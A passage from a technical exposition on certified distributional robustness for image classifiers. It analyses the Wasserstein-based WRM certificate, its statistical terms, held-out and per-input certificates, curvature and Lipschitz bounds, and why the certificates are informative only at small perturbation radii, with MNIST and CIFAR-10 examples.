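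$$\gamma\hat\rho_n + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i) = \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_n)\le\hat\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;T_\gamma(z_i)).$$

The sample part of the certificate thus equals the average loss on the perturbed training examples, and WRM computes nearly the same quantity throughout training. This equality holds only for true maximizers, so after an approximate search one still has to add the corrections. It also holds only for the sample, and for the population the bound is still too high by an unknown amount of up to roughly $2\epsilon_n(t)$.

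### The size of the statistical term

For a network with $d$ parameters whose loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change, the paper gives

$$\epsilon_n(t) = b_1\sqrt{\frac{dM}{n}} + b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are unspecified numerical constants and $M$ grows with the size of the permitted parameter set.

For a modest network with 100,000 parameters and the 60,000 MNIST training images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 1.29. If the loss can reach 10, the first part of $\epsilon_n$ is about $4.1\,b_1$. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so unless $b_1$ is well below 1, the certificate is worse than this trivial loss. Even with $M = b_1 = 1$, reducing the first part to 0.1 would take 100 examples per parameter, or ten million images.

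Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi acknowledge that these bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and their plots of the certificate omit $\epsilon_n(t)$. The plots compare the line given by $\gamma\rho$ plus the average training surrogate with the worst-case loss on the test data. They computed this loss by running the adversary at many penalties. For both the ring data and MNIST, the line stays above the test curve and nearly touches it near $\hat\rho_n$. This is good evidence that the sample quantities carry over to new data, but the plotted line is not a proven bound for the population. The surrogates may also be too low at the 2% of MNIST training points where strong concavity failed.

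As a substitute, they propose applying duality directly to a set of $m$ test examples:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\sup_{x:\,\|x-x_i\|^2\le\rho}\ell(\theta;x,y_i) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

The bound has no statistical term because it concerns only these test examples. The left side is the average loss under the strongest possible hard-budget attack with radius $\sqrt\rho$. An experimenter who reports accuracy under projected gradient descent could also report this bound, and the true worst-case average loss would then be bounded both above and below.

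### Whether the achieved budget carries over

Training might flatten the loss around the training examples but leave it much steeper elsewhere. The same penalty would then produce a larger $\hat\rho$ on new data. Theorem 4 of the same paper limits this effect by showing that, for bounded inputs and under the smoothness conditions, the achieved budget on the sample matches its population value to within an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for all $\theta$ at once.

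The proof relies on strong concavity to keep the adversary's maximizers stable as the parameters change. With squared Euclidean cost, a change in the parameters moves each maximizer by at most $L_{x\theta}/(2\gamma-L)$ times the size of that change, where $L_{x\theta}$ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the parameters. Controlling a finite list of parameter settings is therefore enough to control all of them. As $\gamma$ approaches $L/2$, the maximizers become more sensitive, so the settings on the list must be closer together and the bound gets worse.

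Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi also use the theorem to show that $\hat\rho_n$ is positive for large samples, unless the loss has zero input gradient at almost every input. The certificate at $\hat\rho_n$ therefore normally covers more than the original population. But for a network with more parameters than training images, the error bound in Theorem 4 is as uninformative as the one in Theorem 3. It's simpler to measure $\hat\rho$ again on new data.

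### Newer results on sample size

Several later papers study how a robust loss computed on a sample relates to the population, mostly to determine how large the budget must be for the robust training loss to exceed the ordinary population loss. In that setting, the budget protects against sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows, whereas in WRM it stands for an adversary and, as Gao notes, stays fixed.

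According to Gao, the first guarantee of this kind, by Esfahani and Kuhn, made the radius large enough for the Wasserstein ball around the sample to contain the true distribution. With $n$ data points in $m>2$ dimensions, the radius must be of order $n^{-1/m}$. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and $60{,}000^{-1/784}$ is 0.986, so 60,000 images would reduce the radius by only 1.4% compared with a single image.

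Gao showed that the certificate holds if the worst loss in the ball exceeds the true loss, up to a small remainder, even if the ball does not contain the true distribution. For many losses, a radius of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ is enough. For some linear models, the radius is of order $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on the dimension.

These rates can still have large constants. Gao's covering argument gives a radius of at least $\sqrt{\tau d/n}$, which a logarithmic factor increases further, where $\tau$ describes how spread out the data are. With plain distance as the cost, $\tau$ can be twice the squared diameter of the input space. Two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart, so $\tau = 1{,}568$. For $d = 100{,}000$ parameters and $n = 60{,}000$ images, the radius is about 51, which is more than the maximum distance of 28.

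Gao also applies a finer measure of complexity to neural networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient, and obtains a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ with explicit constants. For squared distance, this result requires a stronger condition on the population, which bounded pixel values do not guarantee.

Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed the smoothness conditions, so their theorem covers ReLU networks and max pooling. They require a finite, continuous transport cost, so the transport cost of changing a label must be finite, unlike in WRM. Their proof also yields a distributional certificate. For budgets within a certain range, the worst-case population loss at budget $\rho - \alpha/\sqrt n$ is, with high probability, at most the worst-case sample loss at budget $\rho$. The reduction in budget accounts for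 sampling error, so the bound on the loss needs no extra term.

The constant $\alpha$ is at least 48 times the product of the largest loss and an entropy term that grows as $\sqrt d$. If the largest loss is 1 and the entropy term is $\sqrt d$, then $\alpha/\sqrt n$ is about 62 for the same network and dataset. The matching radius is 7.9, while the average MNIST image is 9.2 away from an all-black one. A certificate for a small budget would therefore require the worst-case sample loss against an adversary who can nearly erase the images.

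The full constant is larger still, because it includes $1/\lambda_{\text{low}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ is a lower limit on the penalties that the dual formula can select. Le and Malick prove that a positive $\lambda_{\text{low}}$ exists, but they estimate it only for linear and logistic regression. In the logistic case, their estimate shrinks exponentially as the data and parameters grow. They suggest that accounting for the solutions training finds could sharpen the constants.

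Two other recent guarantees again depend on the dimension of the data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a guarantee for its own modified method in the limit of large samples, under a condition that depends exponentially on the data dimension. The paper argues, however, that real data have a much lower intrinsic dimension than their number of coordinates. Chu derives a worst-case generalization bound that needs a budget with the same slow rate as Esfahani and Kuhn's.

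None of these results gives a usable number for an ordinary deep network.

### A certificate from held-out inputs

The parameter count enters the bounds above because training and certification share the same data. If the user fixes the network before drawing $n$ fresh inputs from the population, the bound only has to hold for that one network, so a standard inequality for averages is enough. The derivation below bounds the error rate, which is easier to interpret than cross-entropy.

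When a network misclassifies an input, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, since some other label has at least as much. The cross-entropy is then at least $\ln 2\approx0.693$. An error indicator, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, is therefore never above $\ell/\ln2$. Now consider an adversary who wants errors and pays $\gamma/\ln2$ per unit of transport cost. The surrogate for this adversary satisfies

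$$\sup_x\Big\{\mathbf 1[\text{error at }x] - \frac{\gamma}{\ln2}\|x-x_i\|^2\Big\} \;\le\; \min\Big(\frac{\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)}{\ln2},\,1\Big).$$

The first bound follows from replacing the indicator with $\ell/\ln2$. The second holds because the indicator never exceeds 1 and the penalty is never negative.

The upper bound from duality, applied to the error indicator, then limits the worst-case error rate by $\gamma\rho/\ln2$ plus the population average of the right-hand side. Each value lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the population average of such values exceeds the average over $n$ independent draws by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ at once,

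$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\text{error}(P) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\rho}{\ln2} + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min\Big(\frac{U_i}{\ln2},\,1\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 99.9% confidence, the last term is 0.019 for 10,000 inputs and 0.059 for 1,000. It does not depend on the number of parameters in the network.

Suppose that $\gamma=2$ is above $L/2$ and the user wants a budget of 0.01. Of 10,000 held-out images, 200 reach the cap of 1, and the others average 0.03. The three terms are 0.029, 0.049 and 0.019, so the error rate is at most 9.7% on every population within the budget.

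Part of that figure comes from converting loss into error. An image that the network classifies correctly with probability 0.95 adds at least 0.074 to the sum, even if no nearby image is misclassified. At probability 0.99 the minimum drops to 0.015, so the bound favours confident networks. Any smooth, nonnegative function that is at least 1 on every error could replace $\ell/\ln2$, provided the user recomputes $L$ for it. Squaring $\ell/\ln2$ would cut the 0.074 contribution to about 0.005, but it would add curvature where the loss is high and so require a higher penalty.

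The held-out inputs must not be used to choose the network, the penalty or when to stop training. A public test set that has already guided many design decisions does not qualify. The user can select $\gamma$ on the training data, or list candidate penalties in advance and divide $\delta$ by their number. Allowing 100 candidates raises the statistical term from 0.019 to 0.024.

The same method gives a bound on average loss, but the statistical term then scales with the largest possible loss. If the loss can reach 10, the term becomes 0.19, which is large compared with the loss of a well-trained digit classifier.

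## What the certificate says about a population and not about an input

A distributional certificate bounds an average, and its budget $\rho$ is also an average, so the adversary can leave most inputs unchanged and use the whole budget on a few. A low certificate therefore guarantees little about any particular input.

### An average budget, spent unevenly

With 100 images and a budget of $\rho = 0.01$, the squared distances can add up to at most $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. The adversary can move every image by 0.1, or move one image by 1 and leave the other 99 in place. If one image has a misclassified point at distance 1, and no image has one within 0.1, an adversary with a hard budget of 0.1 per image causes no errors. The distributional adversary can move the one vulnerable image and add one percentage point to the error rate.

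Moving a share $s$ of the inputs by a distance $r$ uses $sr^2$ of the budget $\rho$, so the budget allows a share of $\rho/r^2$ to move that far. For $\rho = 0.01$, the shares are as follows.

| Distance moved | Largest share of inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 9.2 | 0.012% |

The last distance is that between an average MNIST image and an all-black one, so even this small budget lets the adversary turn about one image in 8,500 completely black. A network can't be expected to classify a blank image correctly, but the certificate still has to count the error because the label stays fixed.

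Squaring the distance already discourages such long moves. If the transport cost were the distance to the power $p$, and the radius were 0.1 in the corresponding Wasserstein-$p$ distance, the adversary could move 10% of the inputs by a distance of 1 when $p = 1$, 1% when $p = 2$ and 0.01% when $p = 4$. As $p$ goes to infinity, the share falls to zero for every distance above the radius, and the adversary becomes the hard-budget one. Bai and colleagues use this limit to treat ordinary attacks on individual images as a special case of distributional attacks.

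To cause as many errors as possible, an adversary starts with the images that need the least change. It moves images near the decision boundary just far enough to cross it, and uses the remaining allowance on images farther away. Bai and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using RobustBench networks built to resist attacks on single images. With a Euclidean radius of 0.5, average accuracy was 75.78% when the attack had to respect the limit on every image, and 61.69% when only the root-mean-square change had to stay within it. With a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, the figures were 57.66% and 45.46%. All four figures come from attacks, so worst-case accuracy may be lower.

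### From single-input losses to the certificate

The test-set bound in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* compares a hard-budget attack with the certificate. Its full form places the distributional worst case between them. With $\hat P_{\text{test}}$ as the distribution of the $m$ test examples,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\sup_{\|x-x_i\|^2\le\rho}\ell(\theta;x,y_i) \;\le\; \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_{\text{test}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

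The hard-budget attack on the left has an average transport cost of at most $\rho$, so it produces one of the populations over which the middle expression takes its supremum. The step from the middle to the right is the duality bound.

In the two-input example with a budget of 0.05, the hard-budget adversary raises the average loss by 0.148, and the distributional adversary raises it by 0.184. The distributional adversary does more damage because it divides its budget unevenly between the inputs, and no choice of penalty removes this difference.

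A certificate on the right of the chain bounds the average damage from a hard-budget attack, but a low average under hard-budget attacks does not bound the distributional worst case, as the 100 images show. A bound on the average loss also does not limit the loss on any particular input. If the certificate is 0.05, up to $0.05/0.693 = 7.2\%$ of inputs may be misclassified, because every misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. That is as many as 721 of 10,000 test images, and the certificate does not identify which ones. They may also differ from one population to the next, because the adversary can use its budget on different images.

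### The same bound for a single input

This limitation comes from the averaging. The smoothness argument works just as well for one input. By the definition of the surrogate, every point $x$ within $\sqrt\rho$ of $x_0$ satisfies

$$\ell(\theta;x,y_0) \;\le\; \phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0) + \gamma\|x-x_0\|^2 \;\le\; \phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0) + \gamma\rho.$$

The right side is the distributional certificate for a population that consists of $x_0$ alone. If it is below $\ln 2$, the network classifies every point in the ball correctly, which is a per-input certificate. Computing a reliable upper bound on the surrogate still requires a proven $L$ and a penalty above $L/2$.

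A program that computes the distributional certificate therefore already has the values needed for per-input certificates, but loses the per-input detail when it averages them. The table compares two imaginary networks on the same 100 images, with $\gamma = 2$ and $\rho = 0.01$, so $\gamma\rho = 0.02$.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 96 images at 0.01, 4 at 0.51 | 98 images at 0.01, 2 at 1.01 |
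| Average surrogate | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Distributional certificate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest bound for one image | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Images with a proof at radius 0.1 | 100 | 98 |

The two networks have identical distributional certificates, and neither certificate rules out an error rate of 7.2%. The separate bounds prove that network A does not fail on any of its images when the image is moved by at most 0.1, but they do not prove this for two of network B's images. Network A can still make errors under the distributional adversary, which may move some images farther than 0.1.

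Separate bounds can also use a separate penalty for each image. A simple version needs no search. If the loss at $x_0$ is $\ell_0$ and its input gradient there has length $g$, the loss within distance $r$ is at most $\ell_0 + gr + \tfrac12Lr^2$. Setting this equal to $\ln 2$ and solving for $r$ gives a certified radius:

$$r = \frac{-g+\sqrt{g^2+2L(\ln2-\ell_0)}}{L}.$$

With $\ell_0 = 0.05$, $g = 0.2$ and $L = 4$, the radius is 0.52. If the best available curvature bound is ten times as large, the radius drops to 0.17.

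### Certificates from curvature

Singla and Feizi developed this idea into a full method for single inputs. They replace the loss with $f(x)$, the network's score for the correct label minus its score for a rival label. The network prefers the correct label wherever $f$ is positive, so the nearest point with $f(x) = 0$ is where the rival first catches up. Its distance from $x_0$ satisfies

$$\min_{f(x)=0}\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2 \;\ge\; \max_\eta\,\min_x\Big\{\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta f(x)\Big\}.$$

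Each $\eta$ gives a valid lower bound, because the extra term is zero wherever $f$ is zero. For positive $\eta$, dividing the inner problem by $\eta$ means minimizing $f(x) + \gamma\|x-x_0\|^2$ with $\gamma = 1/(2\eta)$. This is WRM's search with a score in place of the loss. If the curvature of $f$ never falls below $-K$, the problem is convex for $\gamma \ge K/2$, which matches WRM's threshold.

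The program tries up to 30 values of $\eta$ by bisection and takes 20 gradient steps for each, so one image can require 600 gradient computations, compared with 15 in WRM's training search. If the search ends at a point where $f$ is zero, that point is provably the closest one at which the rival ties, and no method could certify a larger radius against this rival. If $f$ is still positive when $\eta$ reaches its upper limit, the distance covered is a valid radius but may not be the largest possible.

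Singla and Feizi tested sigmoid networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.5. They compared ordinary training, training with a penalty on the curvature bound, and training that combines this penalty with the worst perturbations their search finds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius above 0.5.

| Hidden layers | Training | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
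|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 98.37% | 54.17% |
| 1 | curvature penalty | 98.08% | 83.53% |
| 1 | penalty and perturbations | 98.57% | 95.59% |
| 2 | ordinary | 98.37% | 0.00% |
| 2 | curvature penalty | 97.71% | 88.33% |
| 2 | penalty and perturbations | 97.23% | 94.99% |
| 3 | ordinary | 98.39% | 0.00% |
| 3 | curvature penalty | 97.41% | 89.61% |
| 3 | penalty and perturbations | 97.83% | 93.41% |

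The curvature bound is very loose for the deeper ordinary networks, so the zeros are not evidence that these networks are fragile. At a radius of 1.58, softplus networks trained with both measures had certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for one, two and three hidden layers.

With stronger curvature penalties, the search found the provably closest boundary point for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of images at the three depths. Without a penalty, it found that point for only 2.24% of images with one hidden layer and 0.01% with three.

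By default, these experiments use only the label with the second-highest score as the rival. A lower-scoring label could have a closer boundary, so a complete certificate needs the smallest radius over all nine rivals.

Entesari and colleagues take that minimum and replace the search with the formula for $r$ above, using $f(x_0)$ in place of $\ln 2 - \ell_0$ and the gradient and curvature of $f$. The formula only needs a bound on how much the gradient at $x_0$ differs from gradients elsewhere, so the curvature constant need not hold between two arbitrary points. They call a constant with one point fixed "anchored", and on MNIST it was much smaller than the global one. Their method also covers convolutional layers and ELU.

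The results on CIFAR-10 are more modest than those on MNIST.

| Network | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.10% | 52.09% | 40.80% | 29.17% |

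Training for certificates lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by almost 19 points. The fully connected network lost no accuracy, but it started at only about 62%.

These certificates can come close to the true robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.14, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of test images for another fully connected network, and the network's accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack was 48.46%. The true robust accuracy on the test set lies between these figures, so the certified figure is at most 1.3 points too low.

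Per-input certificates can also be computed without curvature. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with a known limit $G$ on how fast the vector of scores can change. Dividing the gap between the two highest scores by $\sqrt2\,G$ gives a certified radius in the Euclidean norm. This takes one forward pass, and the networks can use ReLU. Entesari and colleagues prove that their curvature-based formula gives at least as large a radius as a slope-based formula if the curvature is small enough.

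### Correct answers and stable answers

A per-input certificate usually concerns the label the network predicts, whether or not that label is right. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. A distributional certificate uses the loss against the true label, so its bound also counts mistakes on unaltered inputs.

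In *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020) argue for distributional certificates because a certified radius for one instance doesn't establish how well the classifier performs on the population. They propose certifying the worst-case population loss instead.

The objection is much weaker when the test inputs have labels. Suppose a network has certificates for 930 of 1,000 test images but misclassifies 20 of those 930. The labels identify the 20 mistakes, so the certified accuracy is 91%. This figure describes performance on the test set as directly as an average loss does. With fresh held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality extends this accuracy to the population, with the same statistical term as for a distributional certificate.

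After deployment, inputs arrive without labels. The network's operator can still compute a certified radius for each new input and, for example, send inputs with a small radius to a person for review. A distributional certificate is the same number for every input, so it can't guide such a decision.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi mention that their test-set bound also works with "putative" labels. If these are the network's own predictions, the bound limits how far perturbations can move the network from those predictions, but no longer limits its error rate. It therefore lacks the advantage that Yang and colleagues claim for distributional certificates.

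### Which guarantee suits which threat

A guarantee on average loss is suited to data that drift. When a hospital replaces a scanner or a camera lens ages, some images change a lot and others hardly at all, and the operator cares about the overall error rate. A distributional certificate covers every such pattern of change within its budget. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* cites such shifts as a motivation, alongside adversarial attacks.

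To use the certificate, the operator has to know roughly how large the drift is. One way to estimate this is to photograph the same objects with the old and the new camera and average the squared differences between the paired images. This pairing is one transport plan, and the squared Wasserstein distance is the minimum of that average over all plans, so the measured average is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on the budget required. The method fails if the drift also changes how common each class is, because transport cannot change labels and such a population is therefore at infinite distance. The certificate is most useful before labelled data from the new conditions exist, since measuring the error on such data is simpler and less pessimistic.

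The distributional model can also fit an attacker who alters a whole stream of inputs, for instance if a monitoring system raises an alarm when the average change gets too large. If the attacker must instead keep every change too small to see, the certificate is still valid, but it also covers large changes that this attacker can't make. Certified accuracy at the matching radius addresses this threat directly.

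The average guarantee is of little use against an attacker who picks the input. Someone who wants a particular forged document accepted needs only one success, and a model with an average error rate of 1% could still accept that document every time. The attacker can also search for a vulnerable input and submit it repeatedly. In the example with 100 images, this would raise the error rate from 1% to 100%. The certificate does not rule this out, because the population now consists of a single image, and turning the original population into it would require changing nearly every image into a different one. The budget limits how much an attacker alters inputs drawn from the original population, but does not account for an attacker who chooses the inputs. A per-input certificate holds regardless of how the input was chosen.

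Many applications need a guarantee for a group, such as one class of images or the patients of one clinic. The overall average can be low even when most inputs in one group fail. If a group makes up a share $p$ of the population, the adversary can use the entire budget on it, so the group's average budget is $\rho/p$. For one digit out of ten equally common ones, the budget is $10\rho$, which makes the radius about 3.2 times as large. For one image out of 100 with $\rho = 0.01$, the budget is 1, which allows the long move that caused the error in the first example.

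The operator can avoid this transfer of budget by computing a separate certificate for each group, averaging the surrogates over that group's members only. Each guarantee then holds for every population in which that group's average transport cost is at most $\rho$. Smaller groups have fewer held-out inputs, so the statistical term is larger. With 100 inputs, it is 0.19 for the error rate at 99.9% confidence.

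## Why the certificate is informative only at small radii

The bound $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$ is valid for every budget $\rho$, but it is informative only while it stays below some trivial level. For an error rate, that level is 1, the highest error rate any classifier can have. For the cross-entropy of a ten-class network, a sensible level is 2.3, the loss from giving every class the same probability.

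### Where the bound becomes a straight line

At small budgets, the bound on the sample is exact if the user picks the best penalty for each budget. This penalty falls as the budget grows. Once the best penalty drops below the threshold of $L/2$, the user must keep the lowest usable penalty, and the average surrogate stops changing. Each further unit of budget then adds at least $L/2$ to the bound, while the true worst-case loss levels off.

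One example is a population with a single input at $x_0 = 0$ and the loss $\ell(x) = \tfrac12(1+\sin x)$. This loss has slope at most $G = 0.5$ and curvature at most $L = 0.5$, so the threshold for $\gamma$ is 0.25. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the adversary moves the input to 0.739, where the slopes of the loss and the penalty are equal.

| Radius $\sqrt\rho$ | True worst-case loss | Best bound with $\gamma \ge 0.25$ |
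|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.624 | 0.624 |
| 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 1 | 0.921 | 0.950 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 1.263 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.700 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.950 |

The bound is exact up to a radius of 0.739. It passes 1, the highest value this loss can take, at a radius of 1.095, where the true worst case is still 0.944. The bound grows linearly with the budget and therefore quadratically with the radius, so the values in the last rows rise quickly.

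### How far the adversary can move an input

The range in which the bound can be exact depends on how far the penalized adversary moves the inputs. At the maximizer $x^*$, the gradient of the loss balances the pull of the penalty, so $\nabla_x\ell(x^*) = 2\gamma(x^*-x_0)$. Let $\delta$ be the distance moved and $s$ the length of the gradient at $x_0$. Over a distance $\delta$ the gradient can grow by at most $L\delta$, so

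$$2\gamma\delta \le s + L\delta, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta \le \frac{s}{2\gamma - L}.$$

This limit becomes very large as $\gamma$ approaches $L/2$. If the slope of the loss never exceeds $G$, the same balance also gives $\delta \le G/(2\gamma)$, which is less than $G/L$ for every usable penalty. The achieved radius $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ is therefore below $G/L$, and at any larger radius the certificate is on its straight part. In the sine example, $G/L$ is 1.

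The straight part also limits the certificate for the error rate, which contains the term $\gamma\rho/\ln 2$. This term alone reaches 100% at a radius of $\sqrt{\ln 2/\gamma}$. Since $\gamma$ must exceed $L/2$, the certificate can't be informative beyond

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2}{L}} \approx \frac{1.18}{\sqrt L}.$$

Doubling this radius requires reducing the curvature to a quarter. The same smoothness argument applied to a single input certifies a radius with the same ceiling, so the limit does not come from averaging over the population. An input reaches this ceiling only if its loss and gradient are both zero.

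### The MNIST network

For its main MNIST network, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* sets $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of a training image (9.21). The figures below are calculated from this value and are not results from the paper. They show how much $\gamma\rho/\ln 2$ alone adds to the bound on the error rate.

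| Radius | Budget $\rho$ | Percentage points of error from $\gamma\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 53 |
| 1.37 | 1.88 | 100 |

The surrogates and the statistical term increase these numbers, as would a higher penalty. At a radius of 0.5, the certified error rate is therefore at least 13%, even for a network that misclassifies fewer than 1% of clean images. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that radius is a change of 0.018 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of undefended networks to zero with attacks that changed pixels by about 0.06, a Euclidean distance of roughly 1.7. The certificate becomes vacuous before it reaches changes of that size. As a bound on average loss, it remains informative at slightly larger radii, since $\gamma\rho$ reaches 2.3 at a radius of 2.5.

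An adversary with enough budget can make errors unavoidable by destroying the images, but at a radius of 1.37 it can turn only about 2% of average images completely black. Erasing images therefore forces few errors, so nearly all of the 100% comes from the bound or from weaknesses of the particular network.

Even the value of 0.37 is unproven, because strong concavity failed at 2% of the training points. With half the penalty, it failed at more than 10%. Counting every failing input as an error would add those percentages to the bound. At a radius of 0.5, halving the penalty would cut the contribution of $\gamma\rho$ from 13 points to 7, but the extra failures would outweigh that reduction. These adjusted figures would still be estimates, because the check covers only the training points.

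A penalty justified by a proof would have to be higher. Even if every layer had norm 1, the formula based on layer norms would require a penalty above 2 for this network, so $\gamma\rho$ would reach $\ln 2$ by a radius of 0.59.

### The published certificate curves

In their plots for the ring data and MNIST, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi keep $\gamma$ at its training value, so the certificate is a straight line. The worst-case test loss curves below this line and comes close to it only near the achieved budget.

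A higher penalty would close the gap at budgets below that one. A tighter line at larger budgets would need a lower penalty, which may cause the search for the surrogate to fail.

The test curve is also less reliable at large budgets, because its points there come from low penalties, at which gradient ascent can fail to find the global maximum. The true worst case may therefore be closer to the line than it appears in the plot. Another plot repeats the comparison for the network trained at half the penalty. The line in that plot is itself in doubt, because the surrogates may be too low at more than a tenth of the training points.

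If the surrogates are correct, the line does rule out a sudden collapse, because the worst-case loss on the sample can rise by at most $\gamma$ per unit of budget beyond $\hat\rho$. This fits an experiment in which several WRM networks were attacked by one fixed adversary. Performance declined smoothly, even for networks trained against a weaker one.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic like the others at large budgets, and that efficiently training certifiably secure systems for large perturbations remains an open problem. They also doubt that the usual defences against maximum-norm attacks offer much reassurance at large budgets, because a large maximum-norm attack can make an image unrecognizable to people as well.

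### What the achieved budget measures

At equal $\gamma$, a smaller $\hat\rho$ tends to indicate a more robust network, because a flatter network has a smaller $\hat\rho$. A larger $\hat\rho$ is therefore not a sign of greater robustness, even though the paper calls $\hat\rho$ the achieved level of robustness and the certificate is tightest at that budget.

For the earlier population of two inputs, with slopes 1 and 0.1 and $\gamma = L = 1$, we can compare the original network with a second one whose slopes are half as large.

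| | Slopes 1 and 0.1 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved budget at $\gamma = 1$ | 0.505 | 0.126 |
| Bound on the rise in loss at budget 0.505, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.7575 | 0.568 |
| Exact worst-case rise at budget 0.505 | 0.7575 | 0.505 |

The second network's achieved budget $\hat\rho$ is a quarter of the first's, but its worst-case rise is smaller at every positive budget, so ranking the two by $\hat\rho$ would favor the wrong one. The useful comparison is between their certificates at the same budget, using the best penalty for each network.

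*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* treats small values of the achieved budget $\hat\rho$ as a sign of stability when it compares the five MNIST networks. But a low $\hat\rho$ means little unless the loss is also low, because a network that ignores its input has an achieved budget of zero at every penalty. The search must also have found the true maximizers. In the earlier tanh example, gradient ascent stalls near its starting point, so the computed budget is about one millionth instead of the correct 0.45.

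### Lipschitz bounds

Smoothness is not the only route to a bound on the worst-case loss. If the slope of the loss never exceeds $G$, moving an input by a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $Gd$. The average distance is at most the root mean square, which the budget limits to $\sqrt\rho$. For every population within the budget, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell] + G\sqrt\rho.$$

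This Lipschitz bound needs no gradient search or curvature bound, and it covers ReLU networks. It grows linearly with the radius, so at large radii it falls below the smoothness bound, which grows quadratically. At small radii the smoothness bound is usually tighter, because it uses the gradients at the data instead of the steepest slope anywhere. In the sine example, where the input is at the steepest point, the Lipschitz bound is 1 at a radius of 1 and 1.5 at a radius of 2, while the smoothness bound is 0.95 and 1.7.

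For deep networks, bounds on $G$ and $L$ from layer norms have the same problem. The table shows the largest radius at which each could still give an informative error bound if every weight matrix had norm 2. These radii are based on the same assumptions about the activation and the loss as the earlier formula for $L$, and on the ideal case in which the loss and its gradient are zero at every data point.

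| Weight matrices | Lipschitz bound | Smoothness bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

Each extra layer roughly halves both radii. The bound on $L$ scales roughly with the square of the product of the layer norms, but the curvature-based radius depends on $\sqrt L$, so the two radii shrink at about the same rate. Using slope instead of curvature therefore does not avoid the looseness that comes from multiplying layer norms.

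### First-order gradient estimates

A cheaper calculation keeps only the gradient term and drops the remainder, which the smoothness bound limits to $\tfrac12L\rho$. Bai and colleagues estimate the worst-case loss within a radius $\delta$ in this way, as

$$V(\delta) \approx V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon,$$

where $V(0)$ is the ordinary average loss and, for the cost used here, $\Upsilon$ is the root-mean-square length of the input gradients.

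The gradient-based estimate can fail. At the bottom of the curve in the sine example, $x_0 = -\pi/2$, the gradient is zero, so the estimated rise is zero at every radius. At a radius of 1, the true worst-case rise is 0.23, and the smoothness bound is 0.25.

Bai and colleagues turn the estimate into one for accuracy. Let $W(0)$ be the average loss on misclassified images. If the average losses on correct and incorrect images stay about the same under attack, the overall average can rise only because more images are misclassified. The share of the original accuracy that survives is then at least about

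$$\frac{W(0)-V(\delta)}{W(0)-V(0)}.$$

With $W(0) = 3$, an ordinary loss of 0.4 and an estimated loss of 0.6 under attack, the share is 92%, so 90% accuracy would drop to about 83%. The derivation assumes that the classes are well separated and that small attacks rarely succeed, which is much of what a certificate is supposed to establish.

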